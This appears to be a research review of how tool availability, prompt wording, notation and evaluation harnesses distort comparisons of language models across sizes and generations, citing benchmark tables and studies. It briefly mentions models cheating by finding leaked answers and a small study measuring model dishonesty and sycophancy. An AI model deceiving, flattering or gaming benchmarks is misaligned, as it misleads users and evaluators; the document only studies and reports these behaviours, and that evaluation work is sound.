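| Model | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool available | Called the tool | Correct with the tool and the extra instruction |
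|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |

Unnecessary tool calls cannot explain most of the loss. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lost 380 answers that it had given correctly without the tool, but it called the tool in only 39 trials, so at least 341 of the lost answers involved no call. For example, Flash-Lite correctly identified an anemometer (an instrument that measures wind speed) without the tool. With a weather tool available, it replied that it could only provide weather information.

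The models still had the knowledge, since each had just answered the same questions. Paturi and colleagues describe the effect as suppression, in which the model treats the tool's purpose as a limit on what it may talk about. When they repeated the test after the model had used the tool for the first question in the pair, the models recovered 410 of the 1,056 lost answers but lost 232 that they had given in the earlier test with the tool present.

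They report that the worst-affected subjects were those where the tool's function was closest to the question. For instance, the tool for definite integrals suppressed many answers about indefinite ones. The pattern doesn't always hold, however. Questions about measurement were the least affected, even though "How many metres are in one kilometre?" is very close to what a unit converter does.

Llama 3.3 70B seems to have had a different problem. It called the unneeded tool in 76 per cent of trials. When questions did need the tool, the model always called it but got only 35 per cent of them right, so it may often have failed to turn the tool's output into an answer.

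The extra instruction was four sentences in the system prompt telling the model that tools are optional, that having one does not limit what it may answer, and that it should answer directly when the tool does not fit the question. The average score with the tool available rose from 63.5 to 88.0 per cent, recovering about 70 per cent of the loss. How much a tool's presence hurts performance therefore depends heavily on the rest of the prompt.

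The instruction made some models less accurate on the questions that needed the tool. GPT-OSS 20B called the tool on 72.4 per cent of them, down from 94.4, and its correct answers fell from 84.6 to 79.8 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct answers fell from 95.4 to 86.8 per cent, even though it called the tool as often as before. But Llama's rose from 35.0 to 87.2 per cent and Flash-Lite's from 78.8 to 95.8, so the average over the six models went up. These figures are less reliable than the main result because the grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received only the question and the model's answer, and could not check an answer about today's weather.

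Paturi and colleagues write that the effect does not track model scale. GPT-OSS 20B lost 1.2 points and the much larger Llama lost 56.8, so bigger models are not always safer. Among the three Gemini models, however, whose sizes Google does not publish, the loss shrinks from 76 points for Flash-Lite to 40 for Flash and 34 for Pro. Six models from four families are too few to establish or exclude a size trend.

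Bellam's placebo tools give some evidence from within a model family. They clearly harmed only Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 4 E2B, and the harm came from using the tools. Bellam found that the random results displaced useful searching, so these models saw the code they needed less often. The same happened to Qwen3 4B and 8B, but their success rates did not clearly fall.

### One comparison under three wordings

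Bellam repeated the comparison between Qwen3 4B with the full set of tools and Qwen3 32B with the basic set, using three versions of the system prompt on the same 500 tasks. The main version opens by describing the model as a code localization agent. The first paraphrase gives the model's job as localizing code, and the second instructs it to read the issue and find where the fix belongs. All three require a ranked list in the same format.

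| System prompt | Small model's score minus large model's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | −7.4 points | −10.0 to −4.8 |
| First paraphrase | −4.3 points | −7.0 to −1.6 |
| Second paraphrase | −0.4 points | −3.0 to 2.3 |

The small model is clearly worse than the large one under the main version of the prompt, but almost level with it under the second paraphrase. A researcher who had used only the second paraphrase could have reported that tools let a 4-billion-parameter model match one eight times its size. The 7-point swing between these prompts is not much smaller than the 10.1 points the tools added to the small model's score.

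The choice of tasks also had a large effect. The 4.6-point shortfall on all 1,250 tasks, reported earlier, implies a shortfall of only about 2.7 points on the 750 tasks outside this group of 500. It is also unclear from the gap which model the rewording affected. The second paraphrase may have helped the small model use its tools, or it may have made the large model search less well without tools.

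### Whether tools steady the answers

Tools could plausibly reduce prompt sensitivity, but only if the model makes the same tool call under every wording. A calculator returns the same result for the same sum however the question is worded, so a model that uses one for arithmetic has fewer steps at which an odd phrase can cause an error.

In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) gave six open models, with 8 to 30 billion parameters, questions about molecules, graphs (networks of points and links), music scores, financial tables and mathematics. They worded each question in five ways. The models reasoned without tools in one condition, and in another they could call a tool by writing a line such as "CALL ring_count()".

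The study measures how stable the comparison between two models is. Let D(w) be the first model's accuracy minus the second's under wording w. The spread of the pair is

S = largest D(w) − smallest D(w).

If the first model leads by 10 points under one wording, trails by 5 under another, and has margins in between under the other three, the spread is 15 points. Six models make 15 pairs. The researchers calculated the spread separately for each way of writing the input, such as the four notations for molecules, and corrected for the number of pairs tested.

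| Subject | What the tools return | Comparisons | Clearly wider with tools | Clearly narrower with tools | Median change in spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | The answer | 60 | 37 | 2 | +12 points |
| Graphs | The answer | 45 | 12 | 0 | +3 points |
| Music | The answer to some questions | 45 | 17 | 0 | +6 points |
| Tables | Values the model must combine | 45 | 15 | 0 | +8 points |
| Mathematics | Values the model must combine | 15 | 5 | 0 | +4 points |

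Tools widened the spread in 86 of the 210 comparisons and narrowed it in two, although Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had predicted that tools would halve it. On molecules, the spread widened even though tools raised the models' accuracy from about 50 per cent to between 75 and 100 per cent, which should have narrowed the spread through the ceiling effect described earlier.

The order of the models could also change. With tools, four of the 15 pairs of models in molecules, four in music and two in mathematics swapped places, with leads of more than 5 points in each direction. No pair did so without tools.

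Most of the problems on molecule questions arose when models decided whether to call a tool. In one question, the model has to count a molecule's non-hydrogen atoms. Qwen3 8B called the counting tool under four wordings of the prompt and answered correctly each time. Under the fifth, which shows the molecule before the question, it tried to count the atoms in prose instead, ran out of space and got the answer wrong.

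If c is the share of questions on which a model makes a call, its accuracy is

a₀ + c × (a₁ − a₀),

where a₁ is its accuracy when it calls and a₀ is its accuracy when it does not. Phi-4, for example, called a tool on half of the molecule questions on average and scored 75 per cent. Since models were right about 98 per cent of the time after a call, Phi-4 must have been right about 52 per cent of the time without one. Its call rate varied by 27 points between wordings, which is enough to move its score by about 12. Differences in call rates accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in the comparisons between models on molecules, 75 per cent on graphs and 57 per cent on music.

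The information a tool returns makes the models' answers more stable. When the researchers put the tool's result in the prompt, the median spread on molecules was 2 points, compared with 17 when the models had to call the tool themselves. Supplying the result did not make answers clearly less stable than answering without tools in any comparison on molecules, graphs or music. High accuracy explains some of this stability, but the finding also held when about a quarter of the supplied results were wrong.

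Tools that could do the model's arithmetic made no comparison clearly more stable, and they lowered accuracy for most models. The tools for tables and mathematics included a calculator, and the mathematics tools also included an equation solver. On tables, tools that always replied "no information" widened the spread in 32 of 45 comparisons, more than the working tools did. Four of the six models often kept calling these empty tools until they reached the limit of six calls. The process of calling tools therefore seems to add sensitivity itself. The calculator took one expression at a time, so these results may not hold for models that write and run whole programs.

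Five wordings are also too few to say much about wordings in general. When the researchers allowed for the choice of both wordings and questions, only six of the 37 wider comparisons on molecules remained clear. The main runs used Qwen3 8B with its reasoning mode off, and with reasoning on, it called a tool on 12 per cent of the molecule questions instead of 84 per cent.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much the call rate of several Qwen models varied across the five wordings. The table gives the highest rate minus the lowest, in percentage points.

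| Model | Graphs | Molecules | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 37 | 1 | 34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10 | 43 | 34 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3 30B (mixture of experts) | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 99 | 97 | 98 |

Within Qwen3, the decision to call a tool becomes steady across prompt wordings at 14 billion parameters. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that size reduces the effect of wording on tool use. However, a model with a steady call rate may still call on different questions when the wording changes. On graphs, Mistral Small 24B's call rate varied by only 6 points, yet it switched between calling and not calling on 38 per cent of the items. Scores can also vary when calling is stable. In mathematics, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score with tools varied by 36 points between wordings.

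The largest model, Qwen2.5 72B, which is from the previous generation, varied the most across wordings. It called tools on at least 61 per cent of the molecule questions under four of the wordings, but on at most 3 per cent under the fifth, which ends "Respond with only the option letter." When the researchers replaced the closing instruction in every wording with the same neutral sentence, the model called a tool every time.

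The original sentence asks for only a letter, so a model that takes it literally cannot call a tool. Two prompts that mean the same thing without tools may therefore mean different things once a tool is available. A literal reading can't be the whole explanation, since three of the other four wordings also ask for only a letter.

### Tool descriptions and call formats

The wording of tool descriptions can matter as much as the wording of the question. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski wrote three descriptions of the same molecule tools and tested them with three models. Phi-4 called a tool on 50 per cent of the questions with the first description, 94 per cent with the second and 64 per cent with the third. All three models called a tool nearly every time with the second description. Answers with tools were less stable than direct answers in ten of 12 comparisons with the first description, none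 with the second and nine with the third.

Even the position of the tool description matters. Moving it from the user's message to the system prompt made Qwen3 8B call a tool on every molecule question under every wording. The same move made Llama 3.1 8B less consistent, widening the range of its call rate across wordings from 22 to 52 points. The researchers also cite work by Kazem Faghih and co-workers in which edits to tool descriptions changed how often models chose a tool by an order of magnitude.

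Many models have a built-in format for tool calls, which the harness can use instead of plain text. With this format, Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B called a tool on every molecule question under all five prompt wordings. On other tasks, call rates still varied with the wording, from 28 to 90 per cent for Mistral on tables and from 24 to 84 per cent for Qwen3 8B in mathematics.

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard test of tool calls, which gives a model a request and a set of functions and checks whether it calls the right ones with the right values. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4* explains that the fourth version also tests format sensitivity. The leaderboard reports this result separately and leaves it out of the total score, so a model can rank highly even if its calls go wrong when the format changes.

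Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025) used a subset of BFCL to test how rewording users' requests affects models' function calls. According to Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, the calls matched the reference less often after rewording, and much of the drop came from the values that the models passed to the functions. Some of those values may have been acceptable alternatives, so part of the drop may again be due to strict grading.

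The notation of tool descriptions can change scores even when their content stays the same. *Notation Matters* (Kutschka and Geiger, 2026) compares JSON, the usual notation, with two shorter ones, TOON and TRON. On one part of BFCL, Mistral Small 24B scored 89 per cent with descriptions in JSON and 53 per cent with descriptions in TOON, although it wrote its calls in JSON both times. On another benchmark, TOON raised the same model's score by 13 points. The study tests only one size from each model family, so it cannot show whether the effect changes with model size.

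*Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (2026) compares models from the same developer, but it varies the notation of the data files they read rather than the tool descriptions. Accuracy varied by 12.2 points across four notations for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 5.4 for the more capable Claude Opus 4.5. But it varied by 5.1 points for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by under 2 for both GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2.

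Changing the format of tool calls can reverse how models rank. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, tested 14 commercial models on 309 BFCL questions, having them write their calls either in JSON or as a short Python program. With JSON, GPT-4o scored 81.9 per cent and the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.2. With Python, GPT-4o dropped to 55.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol rose to 82.8.

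Most of GPT-4o's drop occurred because, in longer programs, it wrote the code for a line break instead of an actual line break, so the programs failed to run. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini made the same mistake and lost 20 and 24 points. These losses show that the models could not use the new format, but they are little evidence of whether the models knew which function to call.

Patel and colleagues also added descriptions of unrelated tools until the prompt described 128 tools. This lowered accuracy by 2.3 per cent on average with JSON calls but did not lower it with Python calls. The harm was far smaller than in the experiment by Paturi and colleagues, perhaps because every question in this test needed a tool and the extra tools came from unrelated subjects. The test used only 31 questions per condition, so the figures for individual models are very rough.

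The comparisons between larger and smaller models in this study are inconsistent. Switching from JSON to Python lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score by 24.3 points and raised GPT-5.4's by 2.6, which suggests that size helps. But GPT-5-nano, the small version of GPT-5, gained 1.6 points and had no trouble with line breaks. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 3.9 points and the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 1.3, a difference well within the margin of error.

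Patel and colleagues attribute the failures to older generations of models. Release dates do not fully support this, because GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano did not have the problem and came out seven months before GPT-5.4-mini, which did.

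## Why comparing model generations does not answer the question

The open models in the controlled studies are far smaller than the frontier ones, and comparing generations of commercial models does not fill that gap. The argument for such a comparison is that newer models are larger than older ones and are also steadier when a prompt changes, or gain less from tools, so making a model larger makes it steadier and less dependent on tools.

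That conclusion follows from the two observations only if the newer models are larger and nothing else that affects the result changed along with their size. Old and new models must also have taken the same test, and a difference of five points must mean the same thing for a model that scores 50 per cent as for one that scores 95.

### Whether newer models are larger

Developers of commercial frontier models rarely publish parameter counts or training compute, so outsiders have to estimate them. The early GPT models fit the assumption that newer models are larger. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, they grew by a factor of roughly 100 from one version to the next, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 arithmetic operations of pre-training to continue the pattern. But GPT-5 broke it, since the September 2025 Epoch AI estimate mentioned in the first section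 gives it less training compute than GPT-4.5. Someone who assumed that GPT-5 was the larger of the two would get the direction of any size effect wrong.

Whether GPT-5 used more compute than GPT-4.5 also depends on whether the experiments before the final training run count. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development would grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5's total compute, including experiments, was probably higher. Epoch AI also expected OpenAI to train its next flagship with more compute than GPT-4.5, which would mean that training compute fell with GPT-5 and then rose with the next model.

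Other developers' releases don't form a simple sequence either. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June and Claude Opus 5 in July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes it as an upgrade to Claude Opus 4.8 and no more capable overall than Fable 5. A chart of Anthropic's models by release date therefore mixes at least two product lines, and a later model isn't necessarily more capable.

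### What else changes between releases

A new release changes much more than size, as the move from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 showed. The developer may have trained the model on another model's output, or given it more practice with tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for its September 2026 flagship, credits years of research on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, along with targeted training for professional work. Any of these could change how the model responds to wording or uses a tool.

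Suppose prompt sensitivity falls by 4 points with each model release, and each release doubles training compute and adds a fixed amount of post-training. The fall could come entirely from the compute or entirely from the post-training. The extra compute could also raise sensitivity by 2 points while the post-training lowers it by 6. All three explanations fit the results exactly, and testing ten more releases would not show which is right if compute and post-training kept rising together.

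Training alone can have a large effect. In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, a different training method more than halved one model's unneeded tool use. If a developer had released the two versions a year apart, the difference would have looked like progress between generations.

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic compares successive models on FigQA, a test of reading figures in biology papers, and concludes that progressively stronger models are better at reasoning and analysis with tools. Without tools or extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 52.3 per cent and the newer Opus 4.5 scored 54.9. With an image-cropping tool and a reasoning budget of 32,768 tokens, they scored 63.7 and 69.2. The gain was 11.4 points for Sonnet and 14.3 for Opus, or 0.47 and 0.61 in log-odds. The older Claude Opus 4.1 gained less than either.

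The ceiling effect cannot explain this pattern, because the two models started from similar scores and the gain also grew in log-odds. But Anthropic switched on the tool and the reasoning together, so the whole increase could come from better reasoning. Even if better tool use explains the increase, the model may have improved at using tools because it had more training with them, rather than because it was larger.

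### Whether the test stayed the same

Some researchers repeat an old test on new models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, studied how often models recommend software packages that do not exist, which is dangerous because an attacker can publish malware under the invented name. Spracklen and co-workers had earlier tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024. Churilov gave the same nearly 40,000 prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026.

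Even with identical prompts, the measured error rate depended on the grading method. The first versions of Churilov's paper checked each package name against a fixed list. A later version checked the live registries and stopped counting some correct import statements as errors. These changes lowered every model's error rate by about a fifth, to between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the packages mentioned. For the earlier generation, Spracklen and co-workers reported 3.59 per cent for the best model and an average of 5.2 per cent for the commercial models. Those older figures have not had the same correction, which might make the newer models compare less favourably.

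The choice of measure changed the ranking too. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest error rate per package mentioned (5.02 per cent) but the lowest per prompt (2.15 per cent), mainly because it refused or gave no usable code for 31.5 per cent of prompts. Churilov ran it at minimal reasoning effort to save money, while the other models ran at their default settings. Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model than Claude Sonnet 4.6, invented a smaller share of the packages it mentioned (3.6 per cent against 4.1 per cent).

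Developers' own reports involve more changes than this. For WebArena, which tests how well models use websites, Anthropic replaced the GPT-4 model in the official grader with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and rewrote the grading prompt. Scores can also differ between testers who try to use the same settings. On a financial analysis test, the company Vals AI measured 55.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, while Anthropic measured 61.1 per cent with the same reasoning budget and context length.

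Other problems go unnoticed until somebody inspects the software. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) documents four errors in the software behind maintained public leaderboards, with effects large enough to change the rankings. In one case, the grader wrote entries into the record of the agent's run, so anyone studying the model's behavior from that record would partly have been reading the grader's output.

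### Whether a point still means the same thing

The ceiling effect shrinks tool gains as well as the range between wordings. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 92.8 per cent without tools and 100 per cent with Python. A model that starts at 92.8 per cent cannot gain more than 7.2 points, however much it relies on the tool. Converting the scores to log-odds does not solve this problem, because a perfect score makes the gain infinite.

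Faulty questions are a further problem when scores are close to the maximum. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) sampled questions from 15 older benchmarks and inspected every one that at least one leading model got wrong. On most of the benchmarks, bad questions and wrong answer keys accounted for more than half of the models' recorded failures. Some questions contradicted themselves, such as one that began with ten cattle stalls and later mentioned twenty.

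Because of these faults, even a perfect model may score below 100 per cent, which distorts log-odds as well. Suppose that 5 per cent of the questions have wrong answer keys, and that a tool raises a model's score from 90 to 94 per cent. Over all the questions, the gain is 0.55 in log-odds. Over only the questions with correct keys, the score rises from 94.7 to 98.9 per cent, a gain of 1.65. A weaker model on the same test would need a much smaller correction. A comparison between an old model at 60 per cent and a new one at 90 could therefore understate the new model's tool gain even in log-odds.

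Ambiguous questions could also make a strong model look sensitive to wording. If a question has two defensible answers and the answer key accepts only one, a rewording that switches the model from the accepted answer to the other counts as a change from right to wrong.

### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic fields. It suits this comparison because frontier models still score well below the maximum and developers often test them with and without tools. The tools usually include web search and code execution.

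*Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's scores with and without tools. For Claude Opus 4.7, AI Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Anthropic's score with tools, and There's AI For That's *Humanity's Last Exam* lists a lower score, presumably without tools. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* gives both of DeepSeek's scores for its open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813.

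For Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, the scores with tools come from OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra, and the other scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page of independent test results. The Artificial Analysis scores are presumably without tools, because they are more than eight points lower. If Artificial Analysis did allow tools, the gains for these two models do not measure the effect of tools.

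| Model | Date (2026) | Without tools | With tools | Tool gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April | 46.9% | 54.7% | 7.8 | 0.31 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 55.5% | 63.8% | 8.3 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 54.9% | 63.6% | 8.7 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | August | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 | 0.70 |

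Tool dependence appears to have stopped changing if we compare only the Claude models, but to have doubled if we add the DeepSeek model. With 2,500 questions, each score has a standard error of about one point, so the rise from 7.9 to 8.7 is within sampling error, but the gap between DeepSeek and the others is too wide to be chance.

The size of the models could explain the gap, but so could many other things:

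- DeepSeek may have given its model more training with search and code, or less training at answering from memory.
- The models may have had different tools. LLM Reference notes that DeepSeek does not describe its tool set.
- They may have had different amounts of room to work. With tools, Mythos Preview could use up to 3 million tokens, with the software condensing the text every 50,000. LLM Reference lists another run with similar tools and a limit of 1 million. If a run with tools allows more reasoning than a run without, part of the apparent tool gain comes from the reasoning.
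- Some models may have found the answers online. Anthropic blocked known sources of answers for Mythos Preview and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for cheating in the transcripts, but other developers' precautions may have been weaker.
- The graders may have differed in strictness, especially for Fable 5 and Opus 5, where different organisations supplied the two scores.

The flat trend among the Claude models also does not show that size has no effect. A larger model may need tools less and also use them better, as Bellam found, and the two effects could cancel out.

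Sources sometimes report different scores for the same model. AI Stats lists Fable 5 at 64.5 per cent with tools, while OpenAI's table lists it at 63.8. The higher figure would raise Fable 5's gain from 8.3 to 9.0 points. This 0.7-point difference is nearly as large as the whole spread in gains among the Claude models.

Adding older models to the table would make the comparison worse. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 on this exam, the run without tools used extended reasoning and the run with tools did not. The difference between the scores is therefore the benefit of tools minus the benefit of reasoning. If each added 15 points on its own, the difference would be zero. Anthropic also improved its search for leaked answers for Opus 4.5 and warned that this might affect the comparison with its earlier models. Later improvements mattered less. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) found three more cases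 of cheating and lowered the score with tools from 53.1 to 53.0 per cent.

The table cannot include OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, because the launch table gives its score with tools, 57.2 per cent, but no score without them. OpenAI also reports each model's highest score across all levels of reasoning effort, so even if both scores were available, they might come from different levels.

### One model, two harnesses

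The harness can change a frontier model's score by more than a new model generation does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals a model must work out by playing. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the test, published scores for GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses on the same day. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI designed.

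| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

The two headline scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, are the best under each harness and come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, scores under the two harnesses differ by 36 to 81 percentage points. The model's parameters and training were the same throughout, and neither harness gave it a search engine or a calculator.

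The harness also changes how much reasoning effort appears to matter. Scores at different effort levels span 45 points under the Standard harness, with the lowest score at low effort rather than at none, but only about 3 points under the Provider Adapter. A researcher who used only the Provider Adapter would have concluded that effort hardly matters, partly because every score was close to the ceiling.

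ARC Prize considers the Standard harness the fair way to compare developers, because it gives every model the same interface. OpenAI argues that its own settings better match how people use the model. Both positions are reasonable, since ARC Prize is concerned with the model and OpenAI with the product. But a comparison is unreliable if it uses one harness for the old model and the other for the new one.

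OpenAI's launch table compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the older model's score came from the Standard harness, unlike Astra's, and that TNW's own launch coverage had repeated the comparison without mentioning this. With the Standard harness for both, the improvement is 55 points rather than 92. That is still very large, but the change of harness accounts for about 40 per cent of the apparent gain.

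OpenAI already knew how much these settings mattered. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which it had published in July, describes how retained reasoning and condensed conversations affected GPT-5.6 Sol. With OpenAI's harness, Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

Differences in effort can mislead in the same way. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.2 per cent for that model at high effort, the only level ARC Prize had time to test. This was presumably under the Standard harness, because ARC Prize had not yet started reporting scores for both harnesses. The comparable score for Astra is 54.8 per cent, not the 62.7 per cent it reached at maximum effort.

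### Leaderboards that rank a model and its harness together

ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case, but the problem is common in tests of agents, where a model takes many steps and uses tools. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a leaderboard's ranking of models would change with a different harness. Its main data cover nearly 30,000 attempts at tasks, across nine benchmarks, 13 harnesses and 54 models, counting the same model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models.

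Their method splits the variation in results into parts, much as the prompt share does. Let M be the variance due to lasting differences between models. Let T be the variance that arises because some models do better on particular tasks, H the variance because some models do better in particular harnesses, and E what remains. With t tasks and h harnesses, the reliability of a ranking of models is

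M / (M + T/t + H/h + E/(t × h)).

Reliability runs from 0, when the ranking is all noise, to 1, when it reflects only lasting differences. Adding tasks shrinks the terms divided by t but does not change H/h. If H is as large as M and there is only one harness, reliability cannot exceed 0.5, even with infinitely many tasks. With two harnesses, the limit rises to 0.67.

Someone who wants to know which combination of model and harness works best has no reason to treat H as noise, because a model that suits its harness is a better product for that purpose. Hardy and colleagues found that the leaderboards ranked combinations very reliably (0.935 to 0.994, depending on the benchmark). Reliability for the underlying models was between 0.148 and 0.841, and adding infinitely many tasks would have raised these figures by at most 0.1. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, reliability would have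 risen from 0.148 to 0.153.

These estimates are imprecise because six of the nine benchmarks have only two harnesses and the others have three. The researchers also estimated how well two harnesses agree on how the models rank. For Online-Mind2Web the estimate is 0.151, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

Other results suggest that harnesses matter less on average than the ARC-AGI-3 scores imply. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compares three coding harnesses on seven models. Averaged over the models, the pass rates differ by 0.4 to 1.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. But each harness scored highest on two models, and two harnesses tied on the seventh. If these per-model differences are real, subtracting a fixed amount for the harness would not correct a generation comparison, because the right amount depends on the model. Some of the differences are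 probably noise, since two runs of the same harness could differ enough to look like a harness effect.

*When Agents Fail* (2026) also reports that changing the harness can reverse the order of models within one benchmark. Similarly, Bellam's second harness quadrupled tool gain for the largest model. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) proposes that readers treat each rank as a claim that one model is better than another and check whether the published records support it.

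### Replacing size with capability

Because the size of most frontier models is unknown, researchers sometimes use a measure of general capability instead. A small project in mid-2026 did this to study prompt sensitivity in alignment tests, which look for undesirable behaviour rather than wrong answers. The participants expected larger models to be less sensitive to the prompt. They chose 14 models with a wide range of scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

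The study measured dishonesty, attempts to persuade people of harmful things, and sycophancy. GPT-4o-mini wrote 26 variations of each prompt, from typos to changes of tone, and other models graded the responses. The results showed no general relationship between a model's capability and its sensitivity to the variations. Larger changes to the prompt did not consistently have larger effects than small ones.

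Presenting a request as hypothetical made the models more sycophantic, and this effect did tend to be smaller in more capable models. But the correlation came largely from the low-scoring Llama models, so it may reflect how Meta trained them. The participants also acknowledged that it was one result picked from many combinations of test and variation. Finally, a hypothetical question may not mean quite the same as a real one, in which case the effect is not purely prompt sensitivity.

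The project was too small to rule out a general trend. It had seven original prompts, two of them for honesty, and ran each variation four times. A model's honesty score under one variation was therefore based on eight responses, and changing one response would move it by 12.5 percentage points. Many scores were also close to 0 or 1, where they had little room to move in one direction. On sycophancy, at least, rewording the prompt changed nearly every model's score more than repeating the original did.

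### What linked benchmarks can recover

The best reply to all these objections is that researchers do not have to compare raw scores. They can use statistical methods that put models from different years on one scale, even if no single benchmark suits them all. A typical method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, which is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. The expected score p then satisfies

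log-odds of p = a × (C − D).

Suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 0, a new one has a difficulty of 3, and both have a slope of 1. A model with a capability of 1 should score 73 per cent on the old benchmark and 12 per cent on the new one. A model with a capability of 3 should score 95 and 50 per cent. In practice, researchers start from the scores and fit the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to them. Two models can be compared without having taken the same test, as long as a chain of shared models and benchmarks connects them.

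This deals with much of the ceiling problem, because the gap between two strong models is estimated mainly from harder benchmarks. It also reduces the influence of any one test. Hardy and colleagues fitted a more elaborate statistical model of this kind, with terms for the harness, to their nine benchmarks. They then compared its ranking of models with rankings on four held-out benchmarks. The average rank agreement was 0.79, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.46 for a simple average of scores. The four comparisons involve only 6 to 20 models each, and many neighbouring models in the ranking are almost impossible to separate.

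A method known as observational scaling laws goes a step further and links capability to compute. It uses published results from many existing models instead of training new ones. Within each model family, it fits a line

C = s + b × log(training compute),

where the starting point s differs between families because some developers get more capability out of the same compute. A second curve then relates capability to whatever the researcher wants to predict, such as success at a harder task.

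tmychow's newsletter post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* makes a simple estimate of this sort. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, within eight months, so tmychow assumed that its training methods had improved little between them. He or she fitted a line relating the models' pre-training compute to their benchmark scores, then used it to predict how much GPT-4.5, with ten times the compute of GPT-4, should improve on it. GPT-4.5 did about as well as predicted or better. This is good reason to think that compute still raised benchmark scores at that scale, but the estimate does not cover prompt sensitivity or tool gain.

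In principle, the second curve could predict either of them from capability. If prompt sensitivity fell smoothly as C rose across a hundred models, that would show that more capable models tend to be steadier, and it might predict how steady the next one will be.

Comparing models by a capability index still would not isolate the effect of size. The index can give the same score to a large model with ordinary training and a small one with excellent training, so it cannot show whether size or training does more to reduce prompt sensitivity. Multiplying the slopes from compute to capability and from capability to sensitivity gives the effect of compute only if compute affects sensitivity solely through capability, and if capability gained through better training has the same effect as capability gained through size. Both assumptions are doubtful. A developer that trains its largest models heavily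 on one prompt format could make them more sensitive to format without lowering their scores on ordinary benchmarks.

Researchers could avoid these assumptions by skipping capability and fitting sensitivity directly to compute, with a separate intercept for each family. This would be an improvement because the estimate would come only from differences between models in the same family, although small models distilled from larger ones would still distort it. But commercial models of unknown size and families with only one member would add nothing to the estimate, so the frontier generations that motivated the comparison would be excluded.

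### What generation comparisons are good for

People who use these models usually choose between products, and they do not need to know whether size, training or software makes one better or steadier. A company that plans to replace GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra should test both with its own prompts, tools and harness. It should repeat the test with each release, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit the next.

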